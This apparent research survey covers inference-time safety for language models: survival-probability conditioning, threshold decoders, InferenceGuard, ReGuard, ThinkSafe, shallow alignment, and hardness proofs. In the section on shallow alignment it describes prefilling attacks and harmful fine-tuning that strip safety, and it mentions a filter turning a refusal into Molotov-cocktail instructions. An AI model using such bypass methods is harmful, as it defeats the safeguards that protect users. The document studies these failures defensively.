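The filter can make answers much safer, but only by changing most of them. At a target of 45 per cent, it changed about 56 in 100 answers, of which at most about 16 needed changing. At 5 per cent, it changed about 17 in 100, most of which must have been harmful, but safety did not measurably improve, so many of the replacements were probably harmful too. That is plausible because, with a low cutoff, a replacement token has to be only slightly better than the one it replaces. The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it looks, because the helpfulness judge counted a refusal to assist with a crime as unhelpful.

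The fallback rate was below 10 per cent in most settings but reached about 70 per cent in the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 had no discernible effect on safety.

Threshold decoding stayed closer to the base model's answers than the other decoding methods that used the same estimator, all of which changed every answer. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it raised harmlessness from 76 to 93.5 per cent, while controlled decoding reached 79.5 per cent. But controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λh), and this comparison set λ to 0.2. At that setting, a token that is certain to end safely gains a factor of only 1.22 over one that is certain to end in harm. The safe sampler multiplies by h itself, which excludes the harmful token altogether. None of the experiments tested multiplying by h, so they don't show that a threshold works better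 than Doob's weights.

Unnecessary interventions can also cause harm. When the base model was asked about Molotov cocktails, it declined and suggested learning about their history. The filter rejected one token partway through the refusal, and the new continuation described how to build the device. This could not happen with exact values of h, because the filter would have removed the harmful ending.

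### Exact conditioning without unnecessary interventions

The complaint about unnecessary interventions applies to the sampling method, not to the safe sampler's distribution. Whole-text rejection samples from the same distribution and returns every safe first draw unchanged.

The token-by-token version of the same sampler changes some safe draws. In the two-token example, it picks A with probability 0.136, compared with 0.6 for the base model. Even a program that reuses the base model's choices as often as possible therefore has to replace 77 per cent of the A's, before it is clear which of them would have led to safe answers. This changes 10.5 per cent of the safe draws, compared with 13.6 per cent for the cutoff of 0.5. Both methods intervene unnecessarily because they act before the answer is finished. Rejection avoids this by acting only on finished answers.

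A low rate of unnecessary interventions doesn't guarantee that the output resembles the base model's either. If the cutoff in the example is 0.1 or lower, the filter allows A and blocks only harmful endings. It then never changes a safe draw, but it is equivalent to local masking.

| Method | Safe A text | Safe B text | KL from base model | Safe draws changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.1 or lower | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 nats | 0% |
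| Cutoff of 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 nats | 13.6% |
| Safe sampler, token by token | 0.136 | 0.864 | 0.82 nats | 10.5% |
| Safe sampler, whole-text rejection | 0.136 | 0.864 | 0.82 nats | 0% |

The method in the first row makes no unnecessary interventions but has the worst KL divergence. The rate of unnecessary interventions, like total variation distance, does not depend on what replaces the harmful samples.

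The better argument for a cutoff is that errors in estimating h can distort sampling even when the prompt is safe. On a prompt with a survival probability of 0.999, exact conditioning needs to change only one answer in 1,000, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. But if the estimates for equally safe tokens carry independent random errors of 5 per cent, each step adds a divergence of up to half the squared error, or 0.00125 nats, which comes to as much as about 0.6 nats over 500 tokens. A cutoff ignores these errors as long as the estimates stay above c.

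Near the cutoff, the advantage reverses. With a cutoff of 0.15 in the two-token example, overestimating A's survival probability as 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing A from 0 to 0.6. The same error raises the safe sampler's probability of choosing A only from 0.136 to 0.24. Einbinder and colleagues prove more generally, for exponential weights, that the cutoff is more robust when few tokens have values near c. When they added random noise to their estimates, with a standard deviation of up to twice the estimates' own variation within an answer, harmlessness fell by at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

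Einbinder and colleagues show that requiring every token to have a value of at least c gives the cutoff, while requiring this only of the average over tokens gives an exponential weight. The same choice between limits arises when selecting among finished answers. *Safety Game* (2025) describes a selector that trades off helpfulness and risk across a finite set of candidate answers, with a hard cap on risk for each prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead limits the expected safety cost, which turns the limit into a penalty, and estimates the penalty's size on a small calibration set. The penalty solves the constrained problem for methods that pick among complete answers, but is only a heuristic for token-by-token decoding.

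### InferenceGuard and its safety budget

Robotics and aircraft engineers have long treated safety as a constraint. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues apply that approach to text with a system called InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025). They describe generation as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions to minimise one penalty while keeping another within a fixed limit. The state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The first penalty measures how poorly the finished answer serves the user, and the second measures harm and accumulates as the text grows.

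To enforce the budget, Ji and colleagues add a safety state z that tracks how much of it remains, starting at the full budget d. At each step, the system subtracts the new token's safety cost from z and divides the result by a discount factor slightly below 1. If z reaches zero, the cost of the answer becomes infinite. This makes generation a killed process that ends when the budget runs out, so several doubtful sentences can end it together even if none would alone.

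Their main theorem is that an optimal policy for this problem stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one) if its expected cost is finite. This is because any over-budget text has infinite cost, so giving it a positive probability would make the expected cost infinite. The condition is easy to meet, since a policy that always gives the same harmless refusal has a finite cost. The theorem doesn't show how to find the optimal policy, which is the hard part.

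InferenceGuard searches for a good answer instead. In the main experiments, it generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats, up to a length of 128 tokens. A separate network of about 700 million parameters, the critic, predicts whether the budget will last to the end and how good the answer will be. A continuation receives a large penalty if the critic estimates its chance of staying within the budget at 0.5 or less. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on answers from the base model, so this chance is an estimate of h, and the rule amounts to threshold decoding in blocks of 32 tokens. But among the blocks that pass, the system favors those with the best predicted score and is not designed to preserve the base model's proportions.

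The experiments tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. The table compares the method with best-of-N, which draws N complete answers and picks one. Best-of-N uses the same safety state here.

| Model | Method | Safe answers | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Unmodified | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
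| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Unmodified | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

These gains are large, and on Alpaca-7B, looking ahead at partial answers clearly beats sorting finished ones. But 9 per cent of that model's answers still exceeded the budget, so the optimal policy's almost-sure guarantee doesn't extend to the search. The 100 per cent result for Beaver-7B-v3 comes from one test set, scored by the same cost model that guided the search. Ji and colleagues left the problem of deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards for future work.

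### Survival under the best continuation

The survival function assumes that the base model will write the rest of the text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead ask whether any policy could still avoid failure. They define a margin that measures the distance to failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means that the agent cannot prevent failure.

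Suppose a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and can avoid it only by turning left immediately. The base model turns left one time in ten and otherwise drives on, which makes a collision inevitable. Before the decision, h is therefore 0.1, even though the best continuation is certain to be safe. A filter that requires h to be at least 0.5 would have tried to keep the car out of this position. A filter based on the best continuation lets the car get there and then forces it to turn left. That is safe if a reliable recovery policy takes over, but very unsafe if the base model keeps steering.

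Checking whether the best continuation is safe is a weak test for plain text, because some safe ending almost always exists until the text becomes harmful. An answer to a dangerous request that opens with "Sure, here are the steps" may have a survival probability of 0.02, but the next sentence could still be a refusal. As long as the base model gives every token some probability, a safe ending exists exactly when h is above zero. Both A and B pass this test in the two-token example, and the filter again becomes local masking.

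Checking whether safety is at risk is more useful for agents that act in the world, where refusing may not be safe and some mistakes cannot be undone. Doob's transform also loses its guarantee for these agents, because it can change the probabilities of the agent's choices but not the outcomes of those choices. For example, if a car on an icy road can avoid a crash only by turning left, and the turn works half the time, no choice of token probabilities can reduce the chance of a crash below one half.

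Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail, ReGuard, by training Llama-3.2-1B with reinforcement learning in simulators. ReGuard estimates the safety value of each action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own. When the substitute is free text, ReGuard adds the estimated safety values to the base model's scores before sampling, so these values affect both when it intervenes and what it writes.

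When ReGuard drove a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training, and 85.2 per cent for a controller with direct access to the car's true position. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, approving 44 per cent of the actions from which it then failed to recover. In a shopping task that required bringing a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items, ReGuard succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did equally well, and the test used only eight starting carts.

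A comparison with LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent classifier to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure, which is the hazard, rather than the probability of survival. The classifier could only respond by stopping the car, so the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Pairing the classifier with a capable recovery policy did not substantially improve the results, because it flagged the danger too late for the policy to help.

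In a third task, the guardrail, whose prompt included the correct manoeuvre, gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard intervened at 62 per cent of time steps with the first driver and 72 per cent with the second, so a guardrail that intervenes only when safety is at risk can still intervene most of the time when the base policy is weak.

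The two notions of survival are easy to confuse. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) defines the unsafe region as the set of states from which no intervention can prevent harm. However, the value it computes assumes that no one intervenes and that the model always takes the most likely token. It therefore flags texts that will turn harmful if left alone, many of which a small intervention could still keep safe. The paper's system relies on this possibility. When the value falls below a threshold, the system looks for a small change to the model's internal state that raises it again. Predicting the base model's own path is more useful for this purpose, because steering can't help if the warning arrives only once harm is unavoidable.

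A pure limit also allows the text to come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, raise this objection to earlier control-theoretic filters, which leave little room for modelling errors. They prove that their own filter keeps the text at least a prescribed distance from the toxicity threshold throughout generation if the text starts far enough away. They have tested it only in simulations on a small transformer.

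## The case for training the safe distribution into the model

A decoder that looks ahead has to estimate survival at every step of every answer. Another view is that developers should do this work in training, changing the model's weights once so that its ordinary next-token probabilities become those of the safe sampler. The trained model would then need no survival estimates, judge or repeated attempts at run time. This approach is especially attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out a protective decoder.

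### Learning from accepted texts

The simplest recipe is to draw many texts from the base model, keep those that the judge accepts, and fine-tune the model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights to make the kept texts as probable as possible. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that this aims at the right target. The kept texts follow the safe sampler's distribution q. If r(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to text y, the average training loss is

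−Σ q(y) ln r(y) = KL(q‖r) + H(q),

where H(q), the entropy of q, does not depend on r. The loss is therefore smallest when r equals q.

In the two-token example, a model that fits the kept texts perfectly starts with A 13.6 per cent of the time, the same as the safe sampler, even though nobody has calculated a survival probability.

A real network does not fit the safe distribution perfectly. Lee and colleagues prove that if a divergence of δ = KL(q‖r) remains after training, the network's harm rate is at most 1 − e^(−δ), which is 1 per cent for δ = 0.01 and 9.5 per cent for δ = 0.1. Before any training, δ in the example is 0.82 and the bound equals the base model's actual harm rate of 56 per cent. An imperfect fit also weakens the guarantee for harmless prompts. The exact safe sampler's accuracy can differ from the base model's by at most 1 − h(prompt). Imperfect fitting adds √(δ/2) to that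 limit, so even δ = 0.01 raises it by about 7 percentage points.

### ThinkSafe

Lee and colleagues built ThinkSafe for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training. In ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the model writes one answer to each prompt, and the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B discards the answers it labels unsafe. Lee and colleagues then train the model on the rest for three epochs, updating a small set of added weights.

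Lee and colleagues use the recipe above for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they expected too few acceptable answers, so they put an instruction before the prompt to tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, which they call refusal steering. They leave this instruction out of the training examples, so the model learns to refuse without being told to.

Steering departs from pure conditioning because the target becomes the steered model's safe answers. Their distribution matches the safe sampler's only if the instruction multiplies the probability of every safe answer by the same factor. An instruction to refuse probably favours flat refusals over other safe answers. Suppose that in the two-token example it changed the probabilities of the safe A and B texts from 0.06 and 0.38 to 0.02 and 0.95. The judge would accept 97 per cent of texts instead of 44, but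 the safe A text's share of accepted texts would fall from 13.6 to 2.1 per cent, a KL divergence from the safe sampler of 0.08 nats. In the experiments, steering seems to have prevented more of the harmful answers than the guard filtered out. The guard rejected only 0.16 per cent of the steered answers from Qwen3-8B, and at most 12.9 per cent from any model.

In the table of results, the safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts and the rate of refusals on a set of harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

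| Model | Safety score, before → after | Reasoning score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 → 29.7 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 → 17.4 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 5.1 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 → 4.5 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 → 42.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 → 29.5 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 → 19.1 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

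Safety improved on every model with little or no loss in reasoning performance. Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. But Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training answers and scored the three harm benchmarks, so the gains partly reflect agreement with that one classifier.

The experiments also give some support to training a model on its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size. Learning from another model can still make a model safer, though. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1, which uses a larger model's reasoning, reached a safety score of 13.6 (lower is safer), compared with 19.1 for ThinkSafe, but its reasoning score was about 3 points lower.

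One comparison provides only weak evidence against pure conditioning, because its baseline left out most of the prompts on which the safe sampler differs from the base model. Training Qwen3-8B on the filtered data without steering gave a safety score of 21.3, slightly worse than before training. This baseline drew five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt with a survival probability of 0.5 therefore had a 3 per cent chance of inclusion, and one with 0.1 had a chance of one in 100,000. A fairer test would redraw until an answer passed, which takes ten attempts on average at a survival probability of 0.1.

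Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in reinforcement learning by computing separate gradients (directions of change in the weights) for safety and for reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. To first order, the safety update then does not reduce reasoning performance, but this guarantee does not cover effects that grow with the square of the step size.

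### Limits on what a trained network can represent

A trained network can only approximate the safe sampler because it never rules out harmful text completely. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "bad". The accepted texts never contain the word, so the training data has no explicit negative examples, and the model would probably need a huge dataset to learn to avoid it. A trained model that is harmful once in a million answers may be acceptable, but it will still produce about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion.

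Accepted texts can also be scarce. Kim and colleagues asked for 30-token texts containing "amazing", which the base model Gemma-2B wrote 0.23 per cent of the time. At that rate, 800,000 draws yield only about 1,800 training texts, and a model fine-tuned on them stopped improving well short of the target. Drawing from the model being trained worked better, because it produced more usable texts as it improved. They reweighted the accepted texts to correct for the difference between that model and the base model.

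Kim and colleagues prove a further limit that no amount of data removes. Their theorem covers models and judges that run in polynomial time, meaning that their computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, run in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find), then there is a base model and a judge for which no polynomial-time model that writes token by token can have the conditioned distribution.

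The proof uses 3SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. The base model writes a puzzle followed by a guess at the answer, and the judge accepts the text if the guess is correct, which is quick to check. Conditioning on acceptance leaves only solvable puzzles with correct answers. If a trained model had exactly this distribution, anyone could multiply the probabilities it gives to a puzzle's tokens, and the product would be positive if the puzzle had a solution and zero if it had none. This would be a polynomial-time test of whether any such puzzle is solvable, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

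The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that any actual judge of harm is this difficult, and because the proof depends on distinguishing zero from a positive number, it doesn't limit how close an approximation can come. It also doesn't favour the h-transform over training, because the token-by-token safe sampler is itself a model of the kind the theorem covers. If h were always computable in polynomial time, the theorem would be false. Rejection sampling avoids this limit because it can start again, which is why Kim and colleagues combine it with a trained model.

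### Where the training signal goes

Even if a network can represent the safe sampler, it still has to learn it. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses which positions in a text contribute to that learning when a model is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training objective is λ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model, as in the earlier discussion of a growing penalty.

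Young defines the expected harm of a prefix as the average harm score of the finished text when the model under training writes the rest. At the start of training, with a yes-or-no judge, this equals 1 − h(s). Expected harm is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. This restates the backward recursion for survival. The final verdict equals the starting expected harm plus the change made by each token. Young calls the average squared change at a position its harm information, and these values add up to the variance of the verdict. In the two-token example, that variance is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246. The first token moves the expected harm from 0.56 to either 0.90 or 0.05, which contributes 0.173, or 70 per cent of the variance.

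The gradient of expected harm divides in the same way. Position by position, it is the average over prefixes s of

Cov(expected harm after v, ∇ ln p(v|s)),

where ∇ ln p(v|s) is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of token v. Changes in expected harm from earlier tokens drop out because they are already settled when the model draws v, and changes from later tokens drop out because they average to zero. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. So if the first k tokens fully determine the verdict, no later position receives any signal from the harm term. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon, which is different from the length limit used to define survival.

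The result also holds for fine-tuning on accepted texts, at least for the first step. When training starts from the base model, the average first update follows the gradient of ln h(prompt), which points in the same direction as the negative gradient of expected harm.

The safe sampler adds ln[h(sv)/h(s)] to the log-probability of each token v, where h(s) is the probability that the base model will complete the text s safely. This correction is zero when the choice of next token doesn't change that probability. For example, once a text is certain to end safely, the safe sampler follows the base model.

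Training and the safe sampler treat rarely written prefixes differently. Training weights each prefix by how often the model reaches it, whereas the sampler applies its correction in full wherever h is above zero. Suppose the opening "Sure, here are the steps" has a survival probability of 0.02, and the model under training writes it once in 10,000 answers. The opening then has almost no influence on training. But if someone forces the safe sampler to start from it, the sampler multiplies the probability of any token that guarantees a safe ending by 50. The sampler can't help if the judge has already rejected the text, because h is then zero.

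Young concludes that standard objectives cannot extend safety beyond the harm horizon, however good the optimisation. The exact result holds only when no later token can change whether the output is judged harmful, which is rare in practice because an answer that opens with a refusal can still go on to give instructions. For the ordinary case, a second theorem bounds the squared size of a position's contribution by a constant times its harm information, so later positions get a weak signal instead of none.

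Young also gives a formula for the optimal next-token probabilities. Without the extra terms for recovery, it multiplies the base model's probability by exp(−λ × expected harm after the token). This is accurate when λ is small, but it omits the KL divergence that later tokens will add. In the two-token example with λ = 5, the formula gives A a probability of 53 per cent, while the true optimum is 14 per cent. The expected harm after A is almost zero because the trained model nearly always forces a safe ending, but the formula, much like local masking, ignores how unlikely that ending is under the base model.

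### Safety that depends on the first few tokens

Young's paper reports no experiments of its own and relies on evidence from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models. Over harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The paper also tested base models without safety training by making them begin their answers with a refusal phrase. For Llama-2-7B, this cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase.

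These figures suggest that even an ideal safe sampler would make most of its changes early, so concentrating changes in the first tokens is not a fault in itself. For a prompt on which 68.6 per cent of the base model's answers are harmful, the safe sampler's total KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.314, or 1.16 nats. After an opening that leaves a 2.1 per cent chance of harm, only 0.02 nats remain.

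The weakness appears when an answer does not begin with a refusal. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues it. Qi and colleagues found that as they supplied more of these tokens, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent. The trained models behaved much like their base models after these openings, where the safe sampler would differ most from the base model. Safety in the weights is also easier to remove than is assumed in the argument about open-weight models. Six gradient steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

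*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the early concentration differently. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it with confidence, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at later positions are small if these predictions are nearly certain. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, so the assumption holds only loosely. The two explanations differ on late tokens that are hard to predict but have no bearing on harm. Young's harm gradient is zero at such tokens, whereas under Lyu and colleagues' explanation, fine-tuning on a refusal can still produce a sizeable update there.

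If rare prefixes are the problem, training can include them. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the model differ from its base model at later positions and often made it more robust to common attacks. Young derives a similar remedy, which penalises the model for failing to produce a "recovery" token such as "Sorry" after a harmful prefix. Past the harm horizon, a penalty of size β adds β to the log-odds of recovery, so β = 5 would raise a 1 per cent chance to 60 per cent. Young's penalty favours words that usually signal a refusal, whereas the safe sampler weights each token by the probability of survival after it.

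Later training methods can also move the decision away from the start of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence for multi-turn conversations in which the model assesses the situation before deciding. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. This fits Young's account better than a rule that training only affects the first few tokens. The decision token is still a weak point, because overwriting it made replies safer or less safe, depending on the decision inserted.

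## Whether survival can be computed exactly

Computing h in the toy examples took only a few multiplications, but a real model can produce far more texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token answers. Computing the prompt's survival probability over two tokens takes 50,001 runs of the model, one for the prompt and one for each possible first token, and up to 2.5 billion verdicts from the judge. The number of possible texts grows to about 10⁴⁷ at ten tokens and about 10²³⁴⁹ at 500 tokens.

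A calculation over a huge number of paths can still be easy. A fair random walk of 10,000 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible paths, but all paths that reach the same height at the same time have the same chance of surviving from there. The recursion therefore needs only one value for each height and time, at most about 100 million in total. Text prefixes can't be grouped this way, because the model may give different next-token probabilities after any two of them, though some other shortcut might exist.

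### Counting solutions with a language model

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that a general shortcut for computing survival exactly would also solve #SAT, the problem of counting the true-or-false settings of a formula's variables that make the formula true. #SAT is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, and finding one would prove that P = NP, because a count of the solutions also shows whether there are any.

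The proof builds a language model from the formula. For a formula with m variables, the model first writes m binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and each digit sets one variable. If these settings make the formula true, the model then writes the end token. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens and then the end token. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since the hardest step is substituting m values into the formula.

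Now let the judge accept only texts of exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end token. These are the texts whose digits satisfy the formula, and each has probability 1/2ᵐ, so

h(prompt) = (number of solutions) / 2ᵐ.

Anyone who could compute h exactly could multiply it by 2ᵐ and read off the number of solutions.

For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)" has four solutions among its eight settings (100, 101, 111 and 011), so h is 1/2. Three of the four settings that begin with 1 are solutions, but only one of the four that begin with 0 is, so the survival probability is 3/4 after a first digit of 1 and 1/4 after a 0. The safe sampler therefore starts with 1 with probability 3/4. Listing the settings is easy for three variables, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ settings.

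The rule about length can be replaced by one that looks more like a safety rule, a ban on the two filler tokens. The same texts survive, because the model writes a filler token after exactly those digits that don't satisfy the formula. So h can be #P-hard to compute even when the judge only checks for two banned tokens.

The safe sampler uses only ratios of survival probabilities, but anyone who can compute its exact token probabilities for a single safe text can also compute h(prompt). For any safe text y, these probabilities multiply to q(y) = p(y)/h(prompt), so dividing p(y) by q(y) gives h(prompt). In the example, the base model writes 100 with probability 1/8 and the sampler writes it with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, so h(prompt) = (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. Searching for the single most probable safe text instead of sampling is also hard. Pachet and Roy prove with a similar construction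 that this search is NP-hard.

### Why a simple rule does not help

A finite automaton can check both rules above. It reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Checking the ban on filler tokens takes two states, "no filler so far" and "filler seen".

The difficulty comes from the model, because whether a filler token comes next depends on all m digits together, and in general no short summary of them is enough. Pachet and Roy therefore define the tractable cases by the model and the rule together. If a small state summarises everything in the past that affects either of them, the backward recursion runs over those states and is fast. If the rule is simple but the model can depend on its whole prefix in arbitrary ways, the recursion may have to treat every prefix separately. Some requirements are easy for any model. For instance, a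 program can make a text begin with a given phrase by starting generation after that phrase.

Like Kim and colleagues' theorem, this is a worst-case result, so h may still be easy to compute for a particular chat model and an ordinary prompt. But a transformer can attend to any token in its context window, and nobody has found a small state that summarises what it will do, so developers have to estimate h or compute it for a simpler model.

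### Exact, relative and additive accuracy

The obvious estimate comes from rollouts. A program runs the base model to the end many times from the same prefix, and the share of runs that the judge accepts is the estimate of h. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, gives a number of rollouts that keeps the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, n is about 18,400. This number doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, the length of the text or the complexity of the model, so it holds even for the model that checks formulas. A fixed margin of error like this is called additive accuracy.

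Relative accuracy limits the error to a fraction of h. If h is 0.0001, it takes about a million rollouts to bring the standard error down to 10 per cent of h, and about 3.8 million to stay within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 18,400 rollouts, fewer than two would survive on average, and about 16 per cent of the time none would. Alpay and Kilictas drew only 16 texts for each of 993 tasks that required certain words, and the best draw never contained all of them. Suitable texts existed for at least 76 per cent of the tasks, because a steered version of the same model produced them.

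The safe sampler needs relative accuracy because it compares survival probabilities with one another. Suppose two equally likely tokens have survival probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003. The sampler should then pick them 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Estimates of 0.005 and 0 are both within 0.01 of the true values, but they would make the sampler pick the first token every time. If both estimates are within 10 per cent of the true values, the first token's share stays between 21 and 29 per cent. For prefixes with h above 0.5, an error of 0.01 is less than 2 per cent of h, so the distinction between absolute and relative error hardly matters.

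Relative errors also multiply along a text. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the probability of a whole text of n tokens can be wrong by a factor of up to ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))ⁿ. With an ε of only 0.1 per cent, the probability of a 500-token text can be wrong by a factor of 2.7, although independent errors would partly cancel.

Relative accuracy is also hard to guarantee in general. An estimate that is always within 10 per cent of h is zero exactly when h is zero. Computing such an estimate for the formula model would therefore settle the same kind of NP-hard question as in Kim and colleagues' proof.

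| Accuracy | Requirement | Difficulty for an arbitrary model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Estimate equals h | #P-hard |
| Relative | Within 10 per cent of h | NP-hard |
| Additive | Within 0.01 of h | About 18,400 rollouts for 95 per cent confidence |

Even where rollouts are accurate enough, using them to estimate h for the safe sampler is wasteful, because rejection sampling already produces exact draws by keeping the rollouts from the prompt that survive. At h = 0.0001, one draw takes 10,000 attempts on average, while estimating h to within 10 per cent for a single candidate token takes at least a million rollouts. With 50 candidates at each of 500 positions, even estimating h to within a fixed additive error would take about 460 million rollouts per answer.

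### Small Markov chains and long horizons

Exact computation is easy for a Markov chain with few states. Let Q be the killed transition matrix, which holds the probabilities of moving between live states and leaves out the killed state. The probabilities of surviving n steps from each live state are then

hₙ = Qⁿ1,

where 1 is a column of ones. This is the backward recursion in matrix form, and each further step costs one multiplication by Q.

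*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) builds such a chain for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as file readers and email programs. The state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels. An agent that reads sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network reaches the "violated" level, even if each step looked acceptable by itself. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and estimated the transition probabilities from 285 recorded runs. The table shows their matrix, with survival probabilities calculated from it.

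| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated | Survival, 5 steps | Survival, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

As the horizon grows, each extra step multiplies all four survival probabilities by nearly the same number, 0.93, and their ratios settle at 0.92 : 0.68 : 1 : 1. These ratios form the leading right eigenvector of Q. An eigenvector v is a vector that Q only rescales, so that Qv = λv, and the leading one has the largest λ. For a long horizon, the chance of moving from state i to state j becomes

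Q(i, j) v(j) / (λ v(i)),

which no longer depends on how many steps remain. The function h = x for the fair random walk plays the same role, with λ = 1.

*Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (Lalovic, Georgiou and Kiss, 2026) applies the continuous-time version to an epidemic that ends when nobody is infected. Conditioning on survival until a distant time T makes the infection and recovery rates depend on the time left. As T grows, the conditioned epidemic over any fixed early period approaches a process whose rates don't change over time and are given by the eigenvector. Under those rates the last infected person never recovers, just as the conditioned walker at height 1 always steps up. The result assumes that every live state can reach every other, which guarantees an eigenvector with only positive entries that is unique up to scale.

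The agent chain doesn't meet that condition, because the risk level never falls. The chain still has a positive eigenvector, but few developers would want the conditioned agent's behaviour. It moves from elevated to critical slightly more often than before (13 per cent of the time instead of 12), and then stays at critical forever, since the only way out was a violation. Elevated and critical have the same survival probability, so the transform prevents the violation but doesn't favour the lower level.

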